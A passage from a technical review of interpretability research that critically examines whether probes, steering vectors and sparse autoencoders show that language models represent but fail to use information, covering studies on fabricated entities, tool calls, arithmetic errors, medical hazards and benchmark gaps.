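Park and colleagues adjusted the activations separately for each question. Steering more often adds one fixed vector to the activations on every input, and an obvious choice is the direction that best detects the property of interest. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company Alomana, tested whether steering with that direction works for questions about things that don't exist.

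Researchers gave Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about made-up things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 matched questions about real things. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.000). Yet the model invented an answer to about 70% of the fake questions. When the researchers added the difference between the average activations for fake and real questions during generation, the model refused less often and invented more answers.

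To find a direction that does produce refusals, they used the model's output weights, which contain one vector for each token. They averaged the vectors for words that begin a refusal, such as "No" and "cannot", and subtracted the average for words that begin an ordinary answer. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between the difference of averages and the refusal direction was −0.06. They also built a second detection direction from cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately", and its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.12, an angle of about 83°. The second figure depends on the choice of words. Both lists of favoured words contain "I" and both lists of contrasted words contain "The", which raises the cosine, while "It" is favoured in one case and contrasted in the other, which lowers it.

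Rotating the word-based detection direction by 15° towards refusal worked better. The researchers tested it on new questions, including subtle fakes such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", where nothing in the name shows that it is invented. Refusals rose from 13% to 60% on the 30 subtle fakes and from 40% to 73% on the 30 obvious ones. The model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. Because the researchers used the same vector for every input, this selectivity suggests that the activations already differed between fake and real questions, even for the subtle fakes. This is fairly good evidence of an unapplied representation, although the samples are small.

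Galeone and colleagues tested whether the model fails because the two directions are nearly at right angles, and they rejected that explanation. The cosine in Llama 3.2 1B was also low, at 0.20, but that model refused every fake question. They could also completely stop Gemma from wrapping its output in code formatting with a single direction, even though a detection direction built from activations was nearly at right angles to that one too.

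There is a simple mathematical reason why the angle is a poor guide. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are two directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the readings along the two directions have covariance

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_1\cdot h,\; w_2\cdot h) = w_1^{\top}\Sigma\, w_2.$$

This can be large even when $w_1\cdot w_2 = 0$. In two dimensions, for example, the horizontal and vertical axes are at right angles, but if the activations lie close to the diagonal, a high reading on one axis nearly always comes with a high reading on the other. Park and colleagues did find that benchmarks with wider angles had larger gaps. The rank correlation was 0.976 for Llama, but this is based on eight benchmarks, and the correlation for Qwen was only 0.619.

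### Attention heads and decisions

Researchers can also look for the missing connection by finding the parts of the model that carry information to the decision. Each attention step in a transformer has several heads, each of which separately selects the earlier tokens it takes information from. In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, Floro and Benedetto (2026) looked for heads that link a cultural item to its associated group.

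In one of Floro and Benedetto's questions, a festival wants a presenter on Feng Shui and must choose between a Chinese person and an equally experienced Caucasian American. Models usually pick the third option, "Either could be chosen", although they answer correctly when asked which identity Feng Shui is associated with. Floro and Benedetto replaced the associated identity with an unrelated one and measured how much the odds of choosing "either" changed. They then blocked attention from the associated identity to the item, such as Feng Shui, in two or three heads per model. This reduced the change by 9% to 23% in eight models, and none of 400 random selections of heads from the same layers reduced it as much.

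The experiment is causal, so it is stronger evidence about mechanism than a probe or an angle. But the heads account for only part of the effect, and strengthening them raised accuracy on the cultural questions by just one to three percentage points. The researchers conclude that the models know three to six times more than they act on, though this ratio is based on how far the probabilities of the options move, not on a count of facts. A model that picks "either" might also be following a preference for equal treatment that it learned in training. The benchmark marks this answer as wrong, but the researchers leave open whether it is.

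### Deciding whether to use a tool

Preferences of this kind also complicate the evidence on tools. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, studied when models call a calculator or a search engine. They had each model answer every question ten times without tools, and if any answer was wrong, they counted a tool as necessary for that model on that question. They then made the tool available and recorded whether the model called it.

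The test used 4,000 arithmetic problems and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. Decisions failed to match necessity in 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and in 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. The published counts for arithmetic give these rates:

| Model | Called the tool when necessary | Called the tool when unnecessary | All mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 41.7% |
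| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 14% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 31% | 54.0% |

The two models made different errors. Qwen3-8B mostly called the calculator for problems it could solve alone, whereas Llama 3.2 3B mostly didn't call it when it needed help. Llama even called it slightly less often for problems it couldn't reliably solve than for those it could. Unnecessary calls are arguably not failures, because using a calculator for an easy sum takes little extra work and reduces the risk of a slip.

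Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a tool was necessary and another to predict whether the model would call it. On arithmetic, both worked fairly well for most of the models. For Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers then compared whether each problem actually required a tool, what the first probe predicted, and what the model decided. Most of the mismatches arose between the probe's prediction and the model's decision. Many occurred where the probe was very confident, so uncertainty about the need for a tool doesn't explain them.

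The researchers attribute the errors to the directions of the two probes, which were nearly at right angles in the late layers at the last token. Given Galeone and colleagues' results, this is not enough to explain the errors. Tracing the individual problems is better evidence, but it depends on what the necessity probe detects. Longer arithmetic expressions are harder, so a probe could do well by detecting an expression's length. The model would then represent the length without representing that it is likely to fail.

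The researchers also let the probe decide, forcing the model to begin a tool call when the probe predicted that a tool was necessary and preventing one otherwise. On new arithmetic problems, mismatches fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The information is therefore good enough to base decisions on. But the probe bypassed the model's own choice without fixing it, and the test measured agreement with the necessity labels, not whether the final answers improved.

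### Errors that stated confidence does not reveal

A model may also represent that something has gone wrong without mentioning it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) built arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. Some replacements were off by one, some were ten times too large, and others used the wrong operation, unit or percentage. The models then had to continue from the corrupted working.

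The study tested two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and ran one Qwen model both with and without extended thinking. Probes detected the corruption with AUROCs between 0.985 and 0.997. Their AUROCs stayed above 0.91 on types of error that were not in their training data, so they did not rely on the appearance of one kind of mistake. Without extended thinking, no model expressed doubt in any of its 258 written solutions. When asked for a confidence score, the models almost always gave one of the two extreme values, and their low-confidence answers were wrong about as often as their high-confidence ones.

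This information clearly doesn't reach the model's stated confidence, but using it might not have improved the answers. The models without thinking solved only 23% to 31% of the problems with clean working, and corrupting the working lowered this by four to eight points, so most of the wrong answers must have had another cause. The same probe was also no better than chance at predicting which corrupted problems would end in a wrong answer (AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53).

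An intervention supports the same conclusion. Whenever the probe signaled corruption, the researchers had the model redo the previous step and replaced the old answer with the new one. The share of corrupted problems that set off the probe fell from nearly all to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy did not improve. Goel and colleagues therefore claim only that the corruption can be decoded, not that the model makes errors because it fails to use this information. Developers who want a warning when something has gone wrong may still find the probe more useful than the model's own confidence score.

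### Missed hazards in patient messages

The largest reported gap comes from a medical task. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave models 400 patient messages and notes and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. Physicians had judged 144 of them hazardous and 256 benign. The hazards included drug interactions, allergic reactions, overdoses and emergencies in pregnancy. A program counted a hazard as caught if the model's free-text reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

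Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1%, and raised false alarms on 40 of the benign cases. A linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues subtract the detection rate from the AUROC and report a 53-point gap between what the model represents and what it outputs.

Subtracting one percentage from the other has no clear meaning because they measure different things. The AUROC measures how well the probe ranks hazardous cases above benign ones, without using a threshold. The detection rate is the share of hazards that pass one particular threshold, and it ignores false alarms. A single classifier could have an AUROC of 98.2% and a detection rate of 45.1% if its threshold were very high, so the 53-point gap could appear without any difference between two classifiers.

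Several fairer comparisons are possible:

| Measure | Probe | Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 400 cases | 96.3% | 70.3% |
| AUROC, treating each answer as a yes or no | 0.98 | 0.65 |

The accuracy gap is 26 points, about half the reported figure. For a yes-or-no answer, the AUROC is the average of the share of hazards caught (45.1% here) and the share of benign cases passed (84.4%).

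Part of the remaining gap comes from the program that checked the answers. It looked for "call your doctor" but missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list of phrases, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45.1% to 72.9%, though the model still missed 39 hazards. If the number of false alarms stayed the same, its accuracy would be about 80%, 16 points below the probe's.

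The probe's score may also overstate what Qwen represents about hazards. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real messages from patients' records. A classifier that labelled every physician-written case hazardous and every other case benign would be right on 320 of the 400 cases. The probe did better, but it already reached an AUROC of 0.96 at the first layer, before most of the model's processing.

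Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the misses by changing the models' activations. They also used Steerling-8B, a model that passes information through a layer of more than 33,000 labelled concepts. For this model, the corrections refer to the 132 physician-written hazards.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, suppressing 20 hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
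| Steerling, suppressing 20 random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, raising 20 SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the hazard concepts in Steerling was no better than changing random ones, probably because the concept layer has little influence on the output. Over 99.9% of its activations were below 0.01. Changing the SAE features had no effect on any answer, even at double strength. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The SAE may also have been inadequate, since they trained it on only about 63,000 activation vectors and it was far from sparse, with an average of 1,455 features active at each token.

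The researchers present the interventions at layers 22 and 23 as separate methods, but both add the average difference between caught and missed hazards to the last token. At high strength this corrected up to 24% of the misses and lost few of the hazards the model had caught. The improvement is real, but its size is probably overstated, because the researchers calculated the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on and had no random control at strength 10. The comparison also leaves out benign cases, so a vector that just made Qwen recommend urgent care more often would look successful.

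These interventions did not reliably repair the answers, but that doesn't show that Qwen represented every missed hazard clearly. The direction that separates caught from missed hazards has a cosine of 0.50 with the direction that separates hazardous from benign cases, so the missed hazards lay, on average, less far in the hazardous direction than the caught ones. Qwen may therefore have missed some hazards because it represented them only partially.

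### Partial representations

A model with a partial representation can give many correct answers before it fails. Suppose a model has no general procedure for adding, but estimates the size of the sum and separately works out its last digit. For 36 + 59, the estimate might be "between 90 and 99" and the last digit is 5, so the answer must be 95. If the estimate were "between 80 and 99", both 85 and 95 would fit, and the model would have to guess. A benchmark of small sums might never reveal this weakness, while larger numbers would make the estimate too coarse. In both cases, a probe that detects the operation but not the sum could read "addition" from the activations perfectly.

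In the tool study, a probe detected the need for a search engine on TruthfulQA much less well than the need for a calculator in arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the wording of a factual question gives little indication of its difficulty. With the probe deciding when to use the tool, 19.9% of Qwen3-8B's decisions on new TruthfulQA questions were mismatched, compared with 9.4% in arithmetic. The model appears to represent only part of the information about which facts it will get wrong. A linear probe may also have missed information that the model encodes in a more complicated form.

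The multiple-choice results on science are harder to classify. Qwen and its knowledge probe each answered about 65% of these MMLU questions correctly and chose the same option on 89.7% of them, so the probe must have picked the same wrong option as the model on at least 70% of the model's errors. The activations may contain wrong information, or they may contain no information about the right answer beyond the model's own choice. In the second case, a probe would do best by copying that choice, since it is usually right. The result is evidence against an unapplied representation on most of these errors, but it does not distinguish a partial representation from a missing fact.

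A low probe score does not prove that a model lacks the information it needs to solve a problem. On the multiple-choice version of GSM8K, Qwen scored 47.8% and the probe 50.3%, but Qwen solved 91.6% of the problems when it could write a free answer. It probably had to work through the intermediate steps, and the correct total was not yet in its activations when the multiple-choice format required an answer. The low scores therefore need not mean that the model represents arithmetic badly or fails to use what it represents.

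### Telling the two forms apart

The most useful evidence comes from the items the model gets wrong. A probe's average score on a whole benchmark can be high because the probe succeeds where the model also succeeds. If a probe trained on other questions gives the right answer on the items the model gets wrong, that is evidence that the model represents the information but does not apply it. If the probe also fails on those items, the model may represent only part of the information. The probe also has to read the information the task requires, which for the question about the time in Tokyo means the nine-hour difference and which city is ahead.

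Researchers can learn more about why a model fails by changing the test conditions without supplying new information. Thinking recovered many facts that models had encoded but not recalled, and the free-answer format did the same for GSM8K. If a model succeeds after such a change, it already had what it needed to produce the answer. When only a different format helps, researchers still need to check whether the model used information it already had or computed something new. A failure that persists in every format is more likely to involve a partial representation, although researchers can't test every format.

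An intervention is most informative when it uses the model's own information and doesn't contain the answer. Galeone and colleagues' fixed vector was the same for real and invented treaties, so the difference in the model's responses had to come from the model. KAPPA is harder to interpret because its probe was trained on correct answers. Strengthening the connection between a signal and the output would be convincing evidence of an unapplied representation if it corrected errors where the signal is right and left answers unchanged, or made them worse, where it is wrong. If the representation were only partial, the same intervention would make the output depend more on the faulty signal, and the errors would remain.

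## When does a probe or a feature show that a model represents something?

Both gaps presuppose that the model represents the concept in question. The usual evidence is an accurate probe or an active SAE feature, but researchers can find either one without learning much about what the model represents.

### Can a probe learn the task by itself?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so part of its success may come from the labels. Suppose researchers train a probe to detect whether a city's clocks are ahead of London's. If every training sentence about Tokyo has the label "ahead", the probe only needs to recognise Tokyo in the activations. It will then label new sentences about Tokyo correctly, even if the model represents nothing about time zones. Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* uses a camera as an analogy. Training a network to label a camera's photographs doesn't show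 that the camera has learned to classify images.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn in this way. They trained probes to identify nouns, verbs and other parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, for which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Dog" might count as an adverb, and it would keep that tag in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned the random tags, so a probe has to memorise which tag goes with which word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

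$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points and raised selectivity by 12. Selectivity can also change comparisons between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer is closer to the input, so the probe there may have relied more on recognising individual words.

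Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a model through prompts instead of a separate classifier. It reached 74.48% on random tags, which suggests low selectivity, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on a control task is due to the probe alone. A representation that makes each word easy to identify also makes random tags easier to learn.

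A control task also detects only the shortcut that its designers anticipated. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying an activation vector from a model's written reasoning into another run would recover the right answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting only a vector's position. To check this, the researchers trained control probes on success labels shuffled among vectors from the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the control probes' by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A suitable check for the time-zone probe would be to test it on cities that were not in its training data.

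### Does the model use what a probe finds?

Even a selective probe may find information that the model ignores. Details of the input can stay in the residual stream whether or not later layers need them. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing information from BERT, a Google model that predicts missing words. They first trained a linear probe to detect a property, such as part of speech. If the probe's weights are $w$, they removed that direction from every activation vector $h$:

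$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$

They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction as well, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they measured how well BERT still predicted words, and compared that with how well it did after they removed the same number of random directions instead.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
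|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Before anything was removed, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, a high figure because it could see the words in this test. Removing part-of-speech information hurt its predictions far more than removing random directions did, so BERT's final step relied on that information. Removing information about where phrases start did not hurt its predictions, although the probe could detect that information well. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal on BERT's predictions.

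Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations are important too, but their evidence for this is weaker. They removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, which left hardly anything, and random removal did nearly as much harm. Their finding that BERT does not use phrase boundaries is also limited to one point in the network and one task. They altered only the final layer's output, and they suggest that BERT may have used the boundaries earlier. When they hid the words from BERT, as in its training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it to 57.3%.

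*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the full test in four questions. Does the model contain the information? Does the model perform worse when the information is removed? Is the drop larger than after removing a similar amount of random information? Does adding the information back restore the performance? Adding it back tests whether the removal also destroyed something else. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct parts of speech and retrained the final step, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 97.3%. With grammatical relations it recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal must have destroyed other information. The 2025 paper replaces the repeated probes with mean projection and LEACE, which should remove the target more precisely.

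An intervention with no effect is harder to interpret. Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, studied nine models' activations for Yami, an Austronesian language with little text online. The activations grouped Yami with related and similarly rare languages, but altering neurons linked to specific languages had no demonstrated advantage over altering random ones. The models may not use the grouping, or it may depend on many neurons that this intervention missed.

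### What counts as representing?

These experiments correspond to conditions that philosophers place on representation. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

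A successful probe is enough to meet the information criterion. If $Z$ is the property, $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about it beforehand, and $L$ is the probe's average cross-entropy loss on new examples, then the information that the activations carry is at least

$$I(Z;h) \ge H(Z) - L.$$

For a yes-or-no property that is true half the time, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the property. This is a low bar for any property one can work out from the text, because the text already carries as much information about it as the activations do.

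Testing the criterion of use requires an intervention. In Harding's example, "The man with the children [MASK] at us", BERT correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If BERT relies on a representation of whether the subject is singular, removing that information should make the two verbs about equally likely. But nobody knows how the rest of the network decodes the information, and the same activations also carry the sentence's structure. Harding therefore treats successful probes as stand-ins for what later layers might do. The intervention must make the predictions of all the plausible probes less confident about the property, while leaving other information intact.

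Misrepresentation matters because it can explain a model's errors. If BERT wrongly judged "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, one possible explanation would be that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. That would be a model gap caused by a partial representation.

The criterion of use creates a problem for the other kind of model gap, in which a model represents something but doesn't apply it. Harding defines use relative to a task, so a representation that a model doesn't apply to a task doesn't count as a representation for that task. If a model encodes the nine-hour difference between London and Tokyo but ignores it when asked the time, it doesn't represent the difference for that task. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, avoids this problem by asking whether the information supports behaviour related to the feature in general. A map of Toronto,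 for example, helps to explain how its owner gets around the whole city, not just one journey. A model that uses the time difference to schedule a call could then represent it, yet still fail to apply it when asked the time.

Yetman also drops the criterion of misrepresentation. Someone who holds an accurate map upside down will get lost, so a system can fail reliably even when its representation is correct. The term "unapplied representation" is meant to describe a similar case. In such cases, evidence that the model uses the information elsewhere is therefore more convincing than an accurate probe on the failed task.

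### Do SAEs find the same features twice?

An SAE adds another uncertainty because the features it learns depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They matched the features of two SAEs as closely as possible and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. The SAEs shared 42% of about 33,000 features for Pythia 160M, a small research model, and 30% of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in the other eight.

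The overlap depends on how researchers train the SAE. It was higher after longer training and lower for larger dictionaries. An older design that penalises the total size of the activations was more stable than one that keeps a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap. The share could therefore differ from 30% for the dictionaries in Competency Gaps.

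Many of the unshared features are still interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but the nearest feature in the second SAE was unrelated. A dictionary is therefore better understood as one useful way to divide up the activations than as an inventory of the model's concepts, and a missing feature is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept. Most of the rarely active features were also unshared, so lists of rarely tested concepts may be less stable than lists of common ones.

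### Random baselines and simpler probes

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs could recover the 3,200 known features used to build a set of artificial activation vectors. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. All four types of SAE tested reproduced about 71% of the variation in the vectors, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. If SAEs trained on real models behave similarly, many narrow concepts that a benchmark omits will also be missing from the SAE's dictionary.

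With real models nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose features they had partly fixed at random values. These are their headline scores:

| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automatic labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
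| Changing a chosen fact | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The baselines were partly trained. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. It could still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any direction that training moved it towards, because two random directions in such a large space are nearly at right angles. Trained features may therefore be meaningful, but these scores cannot show that they are.

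Simpler methods have also outperformed SAEs in some tests. As Chanin recounts, Kantamneni and colleagues found in 2025 that plain logistic regression on the activations detected known concepts better than probes built on SAE features. This held when data were scarce, when labels contained errors, and when the test data differed from the training data. Wu and colleagues found that prompting steered a model better than SAEs did. Google DeepMind reported similarly disappointing results on a safety-related task.

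Chanin's May 2026 audit examined the tests in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which researchers use to compare SAEs. *SAEBench* had already found that better scores on indirect measures do not reliably bring practical gains. Chanin reran the tests on identical SAEs, tracked the SAEs' scores during training, and checked some of the tests against *SynthSAEBench*, an artificial dataset with 16,384 known features.

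Two of the six tests failed badly. One measures whether deleting the features for a concept harms a probe for that concept more than probes for related ones. The other measures whether deleting features removes a misleading association, such as one between doctors and men. At some standard settings, both scores fell as training continued, and the second test ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The most reliable test used SAE features to detect concepts in 113 datasets, but even it distinguished poorly between similar SAEs. A good published score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary is suitable for finding gaps.

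### How automatic labels go wrong

A feature's label describes the passages where the feature is most active, so it may not fit passages where the feature is less active. Paulo and Belrose tested the labels for two dictionaries by having a model use each label to separate 100 passages where the feature was active from 100 where it was not. The labels scored 0.72 on average, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, and a quarter of them scored below 0.62.

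Another error comes from absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. An SAE might have a feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general feature may then stay inactive on "lion", even though the word starts with L. A coverage analysis would then not count items containing "lion" toward the general concept, which could make that concept seem untested.

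Label scores cannot show whether a feature matches a concept in the model. In Chanin's audit, the labelling test was repeatable, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over five runs, but he could not check it against ground truth because artificial features have no meaning that a label could describe. Labels for the partly random SAEs also scored nearly as well as labels for trained SAEs.

### Discovering concepts and measuring them

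Defenders of SAEs can accept much of this criticism. The title of a 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), sums up the defence: "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts". Researchers who already know which concept interests them can collect examples and train a probe, which will probably do better than an SAE. They cannot do this when they do not know what a benchmark omits, because they do not know which examples to label.

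Errors also matter less in discovery than in measurement. Someone can check a suspected omission by reading the benchmark, as with computer security in SWE-Bench. A false lead only wastes some time, and a second dictionary with different features may reveal further omissions. This supports using Competency Gaps to generate hypotheses about benchmarks, but not to make claims such as "1% of concepts are missing", which depend on the dictionary being complete and its features being the right units to count.

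### What does a trained scorer show about hidden knowledge?

The probe that Gekhman and colleagues used to find hidden knowledge has an advantage over a part-of-speech probe because the text of a question and a proposed answer does not show whether the answer is true, whereas a sentence contains enough information to identify its nouns. The probe was tested on questions it was not trained on, so it could not have memorised their answers. If it ranks those answers well, the information must come either from the model or from some cue that distinguishes true answers from false ones.

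A probe could find the right answer from cues in the question's wording. For example, the right answer to "Which company produces the Volvo B58?" repeats a word from the question. A probe trained on products named after their makers could learn to favour repeated words and rank "Volvo" first, even if the model had stored nothing about the bus. A useful control would be to train the same probe on the activations of a much weaker model that lacks the facts. The control probe's score would indicate how much of the original score such cues could explain.

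The comparison with output probabilities also gives the probe an advantage, because it was trained on labelled questions and the external scorers were not. Part of the gap might disappear if researchers used the same labels to train a scorer that combines the output probabilities. The gap is evidence that the activations contain information about the truth of an answer that these external scorers did not capture, but not that the model uses that information or believes the answer.

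*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets stricter conditions for belief. The internal signal must be accurate, and the model must use it. The signal must be coherent, meaning that it does not mark contradictory statements as true, and uniform, meaning that it works across different subjects. The correctness probes of Orgad and colleagues would have difficulty meeting the uniformity condition, since they rarely transferred to a different kind of task.

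Calderon and colleagues define encoding by behaviour, so they do not need a trained classifier. If a model completes the Wikipedia passage with "Bobby Paterson", it has used whatever information led to the name, and that information cannot have come from a probe. The model could have guessed, and a model that fails to complete the passage may still have stored the fact. But by Yetman's standard, this definition supports the claim of an unapplied representation better than a probe does, because the model uses the information in one setting and fails to use it in another.

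### Grades of evidence

The following grades run from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

| Evidence | What one may say about a benchmark gap | What one may say about a model gap |
|---|---|---|
| A labelled feature is active on some text | The concept is a candidate, and someone should read the benchmark's items | The model scores badly on items where this feature is active |
| A probe detects the property in new examples | The activations carry information about an untested property | The information is decodable on the failed items where the probe is right |
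| The probe also beats controls for likely shortcuts | The model probably represents the untested concept, in the weaker sense | An unapplied representation is plausible if the probe is right on the failed items |
| Changing the information changes the output as expected | The model can act on a concept that the benchmark does not test | The information can affect the answer, but the model may not normally use it |
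| Removing the information harms a task more than random removal, and restoring it repairs the harm | The model represents the untested concept in the stronger sense | The model has an unapplied representation if the same information is correct but unused on the failed task |

The table covers unapplied representations better than partial ones. To show that a model's information is wrong, researchers would also have to find the wrong value on the failed items and check that correcting it fixes the answers. They would then need to show that the correction doesn't simply force the right output, for example by checking that the same change has the expected effect on other questions about the concept.

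Most of the gaps that Bohacek and colleagues list have only the evidence in the first row. Testing tens of thousands of features by intervention would take a lot of work, but a developer who wants to act on a particular gap needs to test only the few features behind it.

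## Why are the two gaps confused, and how can they be told apart?

Competency Gaps looks for both gaps in the same benchmark items, so a fault in the items can look like a weakness in the model. Faulty items can also hide both gaps, because a model may get full marks on items that mention a concept without testing it.

### Hard items

Bohacek and colleagues call the effect of difficult questions on a concept's score the hard-question confound and leave correcting it to future work. Their way of combining benchmarks worsens the problem, because a concept's score for the whole suite may come from a single difficult benchmark. A concept that occurs only in typical MATH problems would score about 0.05 for Gemma 2 2B, which solved only 5.3% of them, even if the concept had nothing to do with the errors.

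One of Llama's worst concepts was "Mathematical differentiation operators and notation", which few benchmarks outside mathematics would activate. Its low score may reflect the difficulty of mathematics benchmarks more than any trouble with derivatives. But benchmark difficulty cannot explain every low score. For DeepSeek's version of Llama, "LaTeX math code" was among the best concepts and "boxed numerical answers in a mathematical context" among the worst. Both concepts belong to mathematics, and each was active in at least five benchmarks. Bohacek and colleagues suggest that this model handles the surface forms of mathematical reasoning better than its substance, but the boxed answers might belong to harder problems within each benchmark.

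One way to correct for difficulty is to calculate the score that we would expect from the items alone. Let $d_i$ be the share of comparison models, similar to the tested model in overall ability, that solve item $i$. The expected performance on a concept is then

$$E(b,c) = \frac{\sum_i a_i(c)\, d_i}{\sum_i a_i(c)},$$

which is the performance formula with $d_i$ in place of the tested model's own score. Suppose that the comparison models solve 90% of a benchmark's easy items and 30% of its hard ones, and that a concept has a tenth of its activation on the easy items and the rest on the hard ones. The expected score is 0.36. A model that scores 0.35 on this concept shows no particular weakness, whereas a score of 0.15 would deserve a closer look.

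This correction can also hide a real gap. If every comparison model is bad at time differences, questions on that topic will count as hard, and a tested model that fails them will look normal. Evaluators could instead measure difficulty by how many people solve a question or how many steps the solution takes. Neither measure depends on weaknesses the models share.

### Few items

Suppose a model gets half of all items right and a concept is equally active on three of them. Even if the concept makes no difference to the model's success, the model will get all three wrong one time in eight. In general, if the results are independent, a concept active on $n$ items scores zero by chance with probability $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the model's accuracy. The table applies this formula to the 45,199 labelled concepts in Llama's dictionary, and adds the chance of a zero for a model that solves only 5.3%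 of the items, as Gemma did on MATH.

| Items per concept | Chance of zero at 50% accuracy | Expected zeros among 45,199 concepts | Chance of zero at 5.3% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 22,600 | 95% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 5,650 | 85% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 1,412 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 44 | 58% |
| 50 | Almost none | 0 | 7% |

Bohacek and colleagues report more than 8,000 model gaps for Llama outside the categories of the garak tool. Chance could produce most of these gaps if the typical concept were active on three items, but almost none if it were active on ten. Their rule for model gaps sets no minimum number of items, and they don't say how many items the 8,000 gaps are based on, so the total can't be used to estimate how many weaknesses Llama has.

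Counting items can still overstate the evidence, because activations are unequal. A common correction is the effective number of items,

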